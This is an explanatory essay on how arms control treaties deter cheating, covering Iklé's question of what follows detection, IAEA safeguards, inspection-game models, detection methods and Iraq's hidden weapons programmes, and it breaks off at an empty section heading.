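# Deterring breaches of arms control treaties through early detection and credible response

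## What counts as a breach, and how deterrence is supposed to prevent it

In an arms control treaty, states agree to limit or give up certain weapons, or activities that lead to weapons, such as test explosions. No authority above the states enforces the treaty. A government signs because it expects to be safer, or to spend less, if its rivals accept the same limits. Once they do, it may be able to gain by cheating, since a weapon can be more useful to a state whose rivals have given theirs up. The standard answer is deterrence. The argument is that a government tempted to cheat will refrain if it expects the other parties to find out early and respond in a way that would leave it worse off than if it had complied.

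Fred Iklé, a researcher at the American research institute RAND, made the classic version of this argument in 1960 and 1961, while the nuclear powers were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Most of the evidence for and against it comes from later treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The argument is also relevant to recent proposals for a treaty limiting the development of artificial intelligence, though no such treaty is known to be in force.

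### Three families of treaties

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Its other parties must not acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency has little power to punish. If its Director General suspects a breach, he informs the Board of Governors, which is made up of some member states. If the board finds a case to answer, it informs all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The response is then up to the member states and the international community (IAEA, 1985).

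The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its parties and allows none of them to keep such weapons. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), investigates allegations of non-compliance. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, notes that the parties must also help a victim of chemical attack and may not sell certain chemicals to states outside the convention, so states face a penalty for never joining as well as for cheating.

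The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, also made treaties with each other, chiefly on nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the first large agreements in 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive weapons. A 1987 treaty abolished the two countries' intermediate-range missiles, and New START, the last in the series, had a term ending in February 2026. No international agency monitors compliance with these treaties. Each country watches the other with its national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. Most of the treaties forbid the parties to interfere with these means or deliberately conceal things from them. The two sides can raise suspicions in joint bodies such as the Standing Consultative Commission, set up in 1972.

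The state that discovers a breach of a bilateral treaty is also the state that the breach endangers, so it has strong reason to respond. When a treaty has many parties, an agency may find the breach while most governments have little at stake in it. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's non-compliance, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

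### Kinds of breach

A state commits a breach when it does what the treaty forbids while it is still a party. Some breaches are secret from the start. The Soviet Union, for example, carried on illicit biological weapons work while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. After that work came to light, the United States, Britain and Russia set up a three-way process to bring Russia into full compliance. Roberts concludes from four decades of such episodes that some states sign arms control agreements intending to cheat.

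Slow erosion of a treaty is harder to prove. SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty of 1979 that the US Senate never approved, forbade either side to change the throw-weight of an existing missile type (roughly, the load it can carry) by more than 5 per cent. *Verification*, a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses this limit to show how a small excess can go unproven. If the available instruments can establish a 5 per cent change with only about 50 per cent confidence, an accusation based on a test that seems to exceed the limit is about as likely to be wrong as right. Several such steps might add up to a real military advantage, even though no single one would justify a crisis.

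Erosion is also hard to distinguish from legal conduct. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, expected defence ministries to exploit whatever an agreement left open. If it capped the number of weapons of some type, they would try to build bigger, faster and newer ones. He did not take this as proof of hostility, because the same ministries behave the same way when their own governments cut their budgets. An inspector who sees a state move towards a limit therefore cannot tell from that alone whether it is preparing to cross the limit or only making full use of its rights.

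Other breaches are open. A state may announce that it no longer observes a limit, or turn inspectors away. The Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* classes refusal of inspections and detected diversion of nuclear material as unambiguous cases of noncompliance. On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union openly resumed nuclear testing after a pause of almost three years. This broke a voluntary moratorium, not a treaty, but as with an open treaty breach, the other side knew what had happened and had only to decide what to do.

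Lawful withdrawal is not a breach, though it can have the same military effect. Most arms control treaties let a party leave after a period of notice, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty in 2002. Withdrawal can also end inspections. Under the standard terms of IAEA safeguards, a state's agreement with the agency lasts only while the state is a party to the NPT, so a government could build up nuclear expertise and material under inspection and then give notice of withdrawal. Specialists call a fast move from apparent compliance to the forbidden capability a breakout. It may begin with a secret programme, an open breach or a letter of withdrawal.

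Each route tests a different part of the deterrent. A secret breach succeeds if nobody detects it, while erosion can succeed even when detected if the other parties cannot agree that it is a breach. For an open breach or a withdrawal, better sensors add little beyond advance warning, and deterrence depends almost entirely on what the other parties are ready to do.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

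Monitoring is gathering evidence, verification is judging whether that evidence shows compliance or violation, and enforcement is acting on the judgment. People who discuss treaties often use "verification" for the whole process, from satellite photograph to diplomatic protest. SIPRI includes monitoring in verification but treats the response as separate.

In its account, the process begins when an instrument collects data. For example, a tamper-proof IAEA camera photographs a sensitive spot in a nuclear plant at intervals, or a satellite photographs a site that has attracted suspicion. Technicians put the data into usable form, and specialists analyse them. The next step, identification, is to determine whether the event was a violation. If a satellite sensor records what looks like the flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, analysts check whether weather, seismic and radiation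 records support or contradict that reading, and the suspecting government may ask the suspected one to explain. The result is usually a probability that the event was a violation. An innocent event can also set off the whole sequence, causing a false alarm.

Officials and politicians next decide how much the suspected violation matters for their country's security. SIPRI regards this evaluation as a political process, in which people agree more easily on what the evidence shows than on what it means. The government then chooses a response. It may ignore the incident, perhaps to protect an intelligence source, or it may seek a quiet explanation, accuse the other side in public, retaliate, or abandon the treaty. A government that considers cheating has to guess how this entire sequence will unfold, and even an adversary with excellent satellites may prefer to ignore a violation.

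### Iklé's question

The theory of deterrence by detection grew out of a dispute that was almost entirely about monitoring. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Public fear of radioactive fallout pushed the three governments towards a ban. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to determine whether a ban could be policed. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The three powers then suspended testing and began to negotiate.

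Underground tests were the problem, because an explosion can resemble an earthquake on a seismograph. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of doubtful tremors, and the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* puts the possible demands for inspection at up to 100 a year, even if everything below five kilotons were ignored. In August 1960, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in response to an American suggestion of 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Moscow regarded inspectors as spies. Burr and Montford describe a disagreement in Washington as well. Secretary of State Christian Herter would have accepted an imperfect system because he thought it would discourage cheating well enough, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one.

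While both camps argued about how likely detection had to be, Iklé asked what would follow from it. In a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. He then examined possible consequences, from the displeasure of world opinion to military measures by the injured country. He brought the argument to a wider public in *After Detection—What?* (1961), published in *Foreign Affairs* that January.

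In the core passage of his article, quoted by Roberts, Iklé argues that even a very high probability of detection will not deter a government that believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Such a government might frighten the injured party out of responding, find a way around the penalty, or decide that the breach is worth the penalty. Iklé therefore wanted planners to study how a violator might escape punishment as closely as they studied how it might escape detection.

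Opponents of arms control later treated the title of Iklé's article as a rhetorical question with the answer "nothing", and concluded that arms control treaties work only between states that do not need them. Roberts objects that Iklé meant the question literally and set out a programme of responses, though he was pessimistic about its chances. Iklé later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In 1961 his article could hardly have been more than an argument about incentives. Apart from passing references to the Antarctic Treaty, the Korean armistice and the disarmament conference of the 1930s, it dealt with a single treaty that did not yet exist.

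When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, no detection was needed. The United States responded with underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following spring. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. Moscow must have foreseen that Washington would test in return, and evidently judged the exchange acceptable. This fits Iklé's claim that a violator may simply absorb the reaction, but it is weak evidence about treaties because neither country was bound by one.

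The negotiators never solved the inspection problem. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not the underground tests they had quarrelled over. A participant in later test-ban talks recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that underground testing continued intensively. Iklé's point meanwhile entered the literature on inspection. Finkelstein, who cites him, gave inspection three overlapping purposes: to deter violations, to detect those that occur, and to reassure each party that the others are keeping their word. He tied deterrence to the threat of reprisals as well as discovery.

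### The stated aim of nuclear safeguards

A few years later, the IAEA included the idea of deterrence through detection in its safeguards rules. A committee of its board negotiated a model for the safeguards agreements that the NPT required, and the agency issued it in 1971 as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a reprint of that model, defines the objective of safeguards as both "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

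The wording requires timely detection, which implies that a correct finding can come too late to be useful. It also requires the quantity to be significant, so the system does not aim to catch every missing gram. The phrase about unknown purposes means the agency does not have to prove what the material is for, which it could seldom do. According to the IAEA's 1985 guide, inspectors who establish that material is missing need not show that anyone is making a bomb from it.

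The same IAEA guide calls safeguards a deterrent but adds that this function is relevant in very few cases, if any, because states conclude the agreements voluntarily and "not to deter themselves". On this view, inspections ordinarily provide assurance among states that are complying anyway. The guide still tells inspectors to assume a small risk of diversion in every country, much as airport security screens every bag without suspecting any particular passenger. According to an article published by the IAEA, some critics felt that timely detection and deterrence had come to overshadow the state's own undertaking, in the first paragraph of the model safeguards agreement, to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material.

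Paragraph 28 contains no penalty. It treats the risk of early detection as the deterrent, which is the step Iklé had questioned. The model gives only an outline of the consequences, in paragraph 19. If the agency cannot verify that no diversion occurred, the board may report the matter to the member states and the United Nations and may take certain other measures under the agency's statute. The board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the board.

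Iklé's argument and the safeguards text together imply that deterrence depends on five factors: gain, detection, timing, judgment and response. A government starts with the gain it expects from the forbidden weapon or activity. It estimates how likely it is to be detected, and whether detection would come early enough to stop it from getting what it wants. It then considers whether the other parties would judge the evidence to show a violation, and whether the harm from their response would outweigh the gain. Weakness in one factor can make deterrence fail even when the others are strong. Even the best instruments do not deter a government that expects to finish its weapon before it is detected, or expects other states to do nothing after detecting it.

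## The violator's calculation of gain and risk

Iklé's argument can be expressed as simple arithmetic using an inspection game, a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps to rules that it may want to break. The model comes from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. According to Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, the first wave of research on inspection games ran from about 1961 to 1968 and concentrated on inspections for a nuclear test ban.

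### When a breach pays

The simplest version takes the chance of detection as fixed. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the inspected state three possible results. If it complies, it gets zero. If it breaches the treaty and the inspector misses the breach, it gains an amount G. If the inspector detects the breach, it loses an amount C. Let p be the probability of detection as the violator sees it. The breach is then worth, on average,

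(1 − p) × G − p × C.

A calculating government complies when this sum is below zero, which happens when

p > G / (G + C).

The right-hand side is a threshold. It rises with the gain and falls as the penalty grows.

In this model, detection brings the penalty automatically, which is the assumption that Iklé attacked. A small extension, which is not in Avenhaus's paper, removes it. Let r be the probability, again as the violator sees it, that the other parties respond to a breach they have discovered. The violator now loses C only if they both discover the breach and respond to it, which has the probability p × r. In every other case it keeps G. The condition for deterrence becomes

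p × r > G / (G + C).

Suppose that a violator gains G = 4 from a breach that goes unpunished and loses C = 16 from one that is punished, in whatever units a government uses to compare security, prestige and money. Deterrence then requires the chance of punishment to exceed G/(G + C) = 4/20, or 0.2. An inspector with excellent instruments might have a 0.9 chance (p) of detecting the breach, but if the violator puts the chance of a response to detection at only 0.2, the chance of punishment is 0.18 and deterrence fails. The violator gains 0.4 on average from the breach. A much weaker inspector, with a p of 0.5, succeeds if the violator also puts the chance of a response at 0.5, because the chance of punishment is then 0.25 and the violator loses 1 on average.

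Better detection alone would not enable the first inspector to deter cheating. Even if p rose to 1, the product of p and r would reach only 0.2, where the violator is indifferent between cheating and complying. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.25 would be enough to deter the violator.

If C falls from 16 to 1, the threshold rises to 0.8. An inspector with a p of 0.9 then needs an r of about 0.89, and one with a p of 0.5 cannot deter the breach even if a response is certain. If the response only takes back the gain, C is zero and the threshold is 1, so any chance of escape makes the breach worth trying.

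The formula also suggests that a harsher penalty can make up for weaker inspection, provided the violator believes it would be carried out. If C rises to 76, the threshold drops to 0.05, and the inspector can miss most breaches and still deter them as long as r stays the same. The economist Gary Becker reached a similar conclusion about crime in 1968. As Spengler summarises it in a paper on corruption, the best deterrent combines the highest penalty with the least detection effort. Between states, however, a violator may doubt that anyone would carry out a very harsh threat. Suppose p is 0.5, and raising C from 16 to 76 cuts r from 0.5 to 0.08. The product of p and r falls to 0.04, below even the lower threshold, so the harsher threat deters less than the milder one did.

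### Costly inspections and the penalty paradox

A deeper problem with Becker's approach is that p, the probability of detection, depends on how often the inspector chooses to inspect. Inspections use up money, staff time and diplomatic goodwill, so an inspector that expects compliance has a reason not to inspect.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a thinking opponent as if it were the weather. He contrasts a person deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with a driver deciding whether to speed. The walker's decision has no effect on the chance of rain, but the chance of meeting the police depends on how many drivers speed, because the police prefer to patrol where people break the law and to relax where they do not.

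To apply the argument to a treaty, let k be the cost of one inspection and h its hit rate, the chance that it finds a breach if there is one. Let m be the harm the inspector avoids by detecting a breach, for example because it can then prepare for the weapon or stop the programme. If the state breaches with frequency q, an inspection saves the inspector q × h × m on average, so it is worth making only if this exceeds k.

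No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the state complies. The inspector then saves itself the cost and stops, the state starts to cheat, and the inspector returns. The game has only one equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone), and in it both sides act unpredictably. The state cheats just often enough to make the inspector indifferent about inspecting, at a frequency of

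q = k / (m × h).

The inspector inspects just often enough to make the state indifferent between cheating and complying. If every detected breach meets a response, the frequency of inspections times h equals G / (G + C).

The penalty C does not appear in the formula for the frequency of breaches. With G still at 4 and C at 16, if k is 1, m is 20 and h is 0.5, the state breaches with a frequency of 0.1 and the inspector inspects with a frequency of 0.4. If C rises to 36, the state expects to lose by cheating at the old rate of inspection, so it stops. The inspector then finds nothing and inspects less often. Once the inspection frequency drops below 0.2, the state expects to gain by cheating again. The inspection frequency settles at 0.2, half its earlier level, while the breach frequency returns to 0.1.

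In this model, breaches fall only if the inspector's own incentives change. Cheaper inspections, a larger payoff from detection or better instruments would each change them. If h doubles to 1, the frequency of breaches halves to 0.05. The inspector also halves its inspections, because each one is now twice as likely to find a breach. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derives the paradox that the better the verification technology, the less often the parties will use it.

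### Objections to the paradox

The result depends on the inspector having no stake in the size of the penalty. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded that it holds only in some cases, and Avenhaus gives an exception from public transport. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In Avenhaus's model, the transport association keeps the fines, and the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine. If a check costs 1 and the fine is 40, one passenger in 40 travels without a ticket. A fine of 80 reduces this to one in 80, because a larger fine makes it worthwhile to check even when cheats are rare.

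An injured state seldom collects a fine, but its response can still affect m. If the response destroys the forbidden weapon, detection is worth more to the injured state, so m rises and breaches become rarer. If the response reduces that state's trade or risks a war, detection is worth less. In the example above, a fall in m from 20 to 10 would double the frequency of breaches from 0.1 to 0.2. A penalty that hurts the punisher as well as the violator can therefore encourage cheating, because it gives the punisher less reason to look for breaches.

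Tsebelis also applied his result to economic sanctions, where one country first decides whether to misbehave and another then decides whether to punish it. The argument is weaker here because the punishing government has already seen the breach, whereas an inspector has to choose before it knows whether there is one to find. If the government prefers punishing the breach to ignoring it, and the target knows this, a penalty larger than the gain is enough to secure compliance. The paradox therefore applies mainly to the decision to inspect. In Tsebelis's less controversial second case, the penalty is smaller than the target's gain from misbehaving, so the target always misbehaves and no one imposes the penalty.

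Other critics questioned the form of the game. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), an exchange between Tsebelis and two opponents, William Bianco argued for a repeated game instead of a single round. Repetition matters for treaties because an inspector may accept a fruitless inspection today to deter a breach next year. Tsebelis replied in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) with two more models, one in which each side was unsure of the other's payoffs and one in which the players had more than two options. In both, penalties again changed the behaviour of the police but not the level of crime.

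The meaning of a breach frequency of 0.1 is also unclear for a single state. One in ten of the thousands of drivers that police face may speed, but a government deciding whether to build a bomb does not choose at random. Writing about tax evasion, Chiarini and Marzano (2016) warn in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* that such strategies can be tricky to interpret as probabilities. For arms control, the figure makes more sense as the inspector's uncertainty about what the other government will do.

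In a laboratory experiment in Leipzig, reported in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 subjects play 30 rounds for small sums. Half could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft gained 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. In theory, the harsher punishment should have left thefts at 50 per cent and cut inspections from 83 to 20 per cent. Instead, both fell, and thefts fell more strongly. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are less than perfectly strategic. Under harsh punishment, the inspectors kept inspecting more than was rational, so the thieves had good reason to hold back.

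The experiment is weak evidence of how a foreign ministry behaves, but it shows that the paradox arises only if the inspector quickly cuts its effort when cheating declines. An agency with a fixed budget and a legal duty to inspect may not react that way, and this rigidity is useful.

### Announcing inspections in advance

In the inspection game, the state cheats some of the time because the inspector reacts to it. This cycle of reactions would stop if the inspector could fix its rate of inspection beforehand and make the state believe it. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) analyzes an inspector that may announce its strategy in advance, including the probabilities with which it will act. Later writers call this inspector leadership. The inspected state cannot do the same, because it has already promised to comply and so cannot openly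 threaten to violate the treaty.

In the earlier example, with C at 16, the inspector visits with a frequency of 0.4 and the state breaches with a frequency of 0.1. If the inspector instead commits to a frequency of 0.41, with a hit rate of 0.5, the chance of detection is 0.205, just above the threshold of 0.2. The state would then lose 0.1 on average by breaching, so it complies every time, though the inspector does barely more work than before. The inspector announces only the rate and keeps the dates of its visits secret.

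Penalties become useful again under this arrangement. If C is 36, the inspector can secure compliance by inspecting at a rate just above 0.2 instead of just above 0.4. A harsher penalty still leads to fewer inspections, as Tsebelis said, but the inspector no longer has to tolerate breaches.

Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, used a model in which an inspection may miss a violation. When both sides choose at the same time, the model has three possible equilibria, none of which involves certain compliance. Their remedy is for the inspector to move first and put the other side on notice.

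Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, give the idea a more practical form. Before the game begins, the inspector announces a test procedure specifying which observations will trigger an alarm. The inspected state studies it before deciding whether to comply. Avenhaus and Okada report that various international safeguards systems work this way. In Avenhaus's model, once false alarms are possible, complying with certainty is never an equilibrium of the ordinary game, but it becomes one again when the inspector commits itself to a suitable alarm rate.

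The inspector's commitment is hard to keep because, once the state complies, every inspection costs k and finds nothing, which tempts the inspector to skip a few. If the state suspects this, the two are back in the game without leadership. An announcement therefore has little effect unless something binds the inspector to it, such as a treaty that fixes the rate or an inspectorate that does not have to justify each visit by its findings. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a textbook on verification, requires the inspector to announce its strategy "in a credible way". In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) imagines a kind of roulette wheel that decides, with a probability the other side can verify, whether an inspection takes place.

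Von Stengel mainly studies an inspector with a limited number of visits. The problem goes back to Dresher's 1962 RAND memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, in which an inspector may examine only a fixed number of items, such as seismic events under a test ban. The inspected state can count the visits, so it knows when the inspector has none left.

The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. The state wants to cheat once. It gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it is caught, and an inspection during the breach always catches it. Let x be the probability that the inspector uses its visit in the first period. If the state cheats at once, it can expect (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x. If it waits, it can expect x, because it can cheat safely in the second period if the inspector has used its visit, but has to comply if the visit remains. The two expectations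 are equal when x is 1/3. The state does better to wait when x is higher than that, and to cheat at once when x is lower.

Leadership, in which the inspector commits in advance to a probability of inspecting, helps the inspector but does not secure full compliance. Suppose a detected breach harms the inspector half as much as an undetected one. In von Stengel's equations, the state then cheats in the first period two times out of three if the inspector makes no commitment. If the inspector commits to inspecting in the first period with probability x = 1/3, the state complies in that period and cheats in the second only if the inspector has already used its visit, which happens one time in three. This commitment halves the inspector's expected loss. Von Stengel proves that, in general, under leadership the state complies while inspections remain and cheats once they have run out.

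This bears on the 1960 test-ban dispute over whether to allow three inspections or 20. Suppose that 100 tremors a year could each hide a test, that the violator wants to carry out one test, that an inspection never misses it, and that the penalty is four times the gain. With these invented figures, von Stengel's formula puts the chance that the inspections run out in time for a safe test at about 86 per cent with a quota of three and about 14 per cent with a quota of 20. The large difference matters more than the exact numbers. When the quota is far below the number of suspicious events, a patient violator has a good chance of being able to wait until the inspections run out, even if the inspector uses them as well as possible.

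### What the calculation takes for granted

These models treat the state as one actor that weighs its own gains and losses. In practice, different people may receive G and bear C. A weapons programme can bring its sponsors money and influence while the whole country suffers the sanctions. Suppose the group that decides enjoys the full gain of 4 but bears only a quarter of the loss of 16. Its threshold is then 4/8, or 0.5, instead of 0.2. A penalty that looks sufficient from outside may therefore fail because most of it falls on people who did not make the decision.

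Governments do not necessarily calculate in this way either. Tsebelis points out that players do not need perfect reasoning to reach his equilibrium, since they will also reach it by switching to whatever has recently worked better. But they need many rounds to learn. The subjects in Leipzig had 30, whereas a government may face the decision to break a major treaty once in a generation.

The models usually assume that the inspector also knows the violator's payoffs. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991), which made deterrence the central consideration in designing a monitoring system, started from an inspector who is unsure of them. If C is 16 but the inspector cannot tell whether G is 4 or 12, the threshold may be 0.2 or about 0.43. An inspection rate just high enough to deter a government with the lower G will not deter one with the higher G, and the rate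 that deters both is more than twice as high. The inspector has to decide how much more to spend on inspection in case it faces the more tempted government.

Most states, most of the time, appear to have no wish to cheat. *Inspector Leadership* notes that inspected parties choose to comply in the vast majority of cases. Officials have often complained to game theorists that their models presume bad faith in a state that has ratified a treaty. Avenhaus answers that the models must include the option of cheating to show that compliance is the better choice. That is a fair defence of the method, but a record of compliance does not by itself show that inspections deterred anyone, because a government for which G is zero or less would have complied without them.

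Even where the payoffs are right, deterrence depends on what the violator believes about p and r. If both are 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2, a violator that estimates each at 0.4 gets a product of 0.16 and cheats, although the true product is 0.25. The treaty has failed even though the breach was a mistake for the violator. Secret monitoring can catch a violator without having deterred it, so a government that hides the quality of its satellites to protect them gives up some of their deterrent effect. Conversely, a would-be violator that overestimates the inspector may comply with a treaty that no one could have enforced, at least until it learns the truth.

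Finally, the gain may be too large for any penalty to match. With C still at 16, a G of 400 puts the threshold at about 0.96, which an inspector with a p of 0.9 cannot reach even if a response is certain. A government might value a weapon this highly if it believed its survival depended on having one, and it might then accept ruinous sanctions that would deter a less frightened state. Other countries could still try to stop it before the weapon was ready, or give it less reason to want one.

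## How breaches are detected, and why states limit inspection

In the inspection game, an inspector can raise the chance of detection by working harder. In practice, inspectors detect breaches by combining several kinds of evidence, and the inspected state controls access to most of them.

### Where the evidence comes from

Inspection usually starts with a declaration, in which a state lists the sites, materials or weapons that a treaty covers. Even a dishonest declaration is useful, because it gives inspectors something to check. If an exporter's records show a shipment of uranium that the importer never declared, the importer has to explain the gap.

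Nuclear inspectors check declarations through material accounting. They take the stock at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The two figures seldom match exactly, because some material sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste. In a large plant, measurement error alone can exceed the amount of material needed for a bomb. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, and the IAEA assumes that about 8 kg could be enough for one weapon. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between measurements.

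States can use satellites and other national technical means to monitor a treaty partner without its permission. The photographic satellites that SIPRI described in 1985 took pictures only where ground operators directed them, so a government with no reason to suspect a building might never look at it closely. Coverage is far denser now, but a satellite photograph still does not show the work going on under a roof.

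Inspectors can enter buildings. On routine inspections, they visit declared sites at intervals that the state can roughly predict, and these visits are best at confirming that declared material is still there. Short-notice inspections give the state less time to move equipment or clean a room. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party can demand a challenge inspection of any suspect site on another party's territory.

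Environmental sampling has made it much harder for states to remove the traces of secret nuclear work. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a surface, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium, some of them a thousandth of a millimetre across. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A uranium particle containing 60 per cent uranium-235 shows that someone has enriched uranium to that level, though not necessarily in that room, because particles travel on clothing and second-hand equipment.

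Defectors and whistleblowers can explain what a project is for, which instruments rarely reveal. But defections are unpredictable, and some informants lie. An Iraqi exile code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the US government used his story in its public case for invading Iraq in 2003.

### How the chances combine

Suppose satellites have a 0.3 chance of revealing a secret weapons plant, environmental samples a 0.4 chance and informants a 0.2 chance. If the three are independent, the probability that all of them miss the plant is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.34. The combined chance of detection is about 0.66, much higher than the chance from any one source.

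Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose that all three sources are useless unless the inspecting side already has some idea where to look, which it does only half the time. When it does, their chances of detecting a breach are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. Each source's average chance is the same as before, but the combined chance falls from 0.66 to 0.48 because the sources now tend to fail together.

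Inspectors also have to sample, since they can rarely check everything. Imagine a store of 100 sealed containers, five of which the state has tampered with. If inspectors open 20 at random, the chance that they miss all five is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32.

Inspectors who check a fifth of the store have a 0.68 chance of finding at least one of the five. They would have to open 37 containers to raise that chance to 0.9.

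If a violator empties a single container, inspectors have only a 0.2 chance of opening it, but they will see the loss if they do. If the violator takes a little from each of 20 containers, inspectors are almost certain to open at least one but may need a precise instrument to notice anything wrong. In the original example, an instrument that misses half of the tampered containers it checks would cut the chance of detection from 0.68 to 0.41. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks on many items with exact measurements of a few.

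An inspectorate with a fixed budget must also divide its effort among states. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, studied this problem for two inspected parties, with the IAEA in mind. They found that if each extra unit of effort improves detection less than the one before, the inspector should split its effort between the two parties in a fixed division. If each extra unit improves detection more, the inspector should choose one party at random and concentrate on it.

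For example, suppose an inspector has two teams to cover two states. If one team has a 0.5 chance of detecting a breach and two teams together have a 0.75 chance, sending one team to each state gives both states a p of 0.5, while sending both teams to a randomly chosen state gives each a p of only 0.375. Now suppose one team has only a 0.1 chance, because it can do little more than check paperwork, but two teams can search the site properly and have a 0.8 chance. Splitting the teams gives each state a p of 0.1, while sending them together to a randomly chosen state gives each a p of 0.4. If deterrence requires a p of 0.2, as in the earlier example where a response is certain, only sending the teams together succeeds. This works only if neither state learns which one the inspector has chosen until it is too late to hide a breach.

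Avenhaus and Kilgour conclude that rules that fix in advance how inspection effort is divided can waste much of it. For years the IAEA spent a large share of its effort in Canada, West Germany and Japan, mainly because those countries had so much declared material to count.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

These calculations hold only if inspectors are sampling from the right places. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections of its declared nuclear material, most of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. In the 1980s, inspectors came about twice a year, counted the fuel for the research reactors and correctly found it all present. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at large plants that it never declared. Its main method separated isotopes with huge electromagnets, a technique from the American wartime bomb project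 that other countries had abandoned as wasteful.

Other sources of evidence did not make up for what the inspectors missed. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq also hid the extent and progress of the programme from the United States until the Gulf War of 1991.

After Iraq's defeat in that war, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect alongside the IAEA, with a right of access to undeclared sites. A defector described the electromagnetic programme. In June 1991, Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of a site, but the inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while guards fired warning shots. In September, another team found documents on weapon design in Baghdad and spent four days in a car park because officials would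 not let the team take the documents away.

The biological programme took longer to uncover. UNSCOM's inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. It disclosed that it had put them into bombs and missile warheads only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan in August following a family dispute. Coe and Vaynman attribute the discovery of the programme to the luck of Kamel's defection, which gives too little credit to the inspectors, who had already detected it by accounting.

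### The Additional Protocol

Before 1991, the IAEA checked that declared material stayed in place but did little to find out whether the declarations were complete. It could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed grounds for suspicion and rarely asked. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to safeguards agreements that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

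A state that accepts the protocol has to declare its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and its exports of specialised equipment, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can compare these reports with satellite pictures and with what other states say they have sold. They can ask to visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting, and they can take environmental samples during these visits.

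These powers are still much weaker than those UNSCOM had in Iraq. The state may restrict what inspectors see, such as by covering equipment, to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons. Inspectors need separate approval from the board to sample the air or water of a whole region. Signing a protocol is also voluntary, and some countries with nuclear industries, including Brazil, long declined to do so.

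### A convention without inspections

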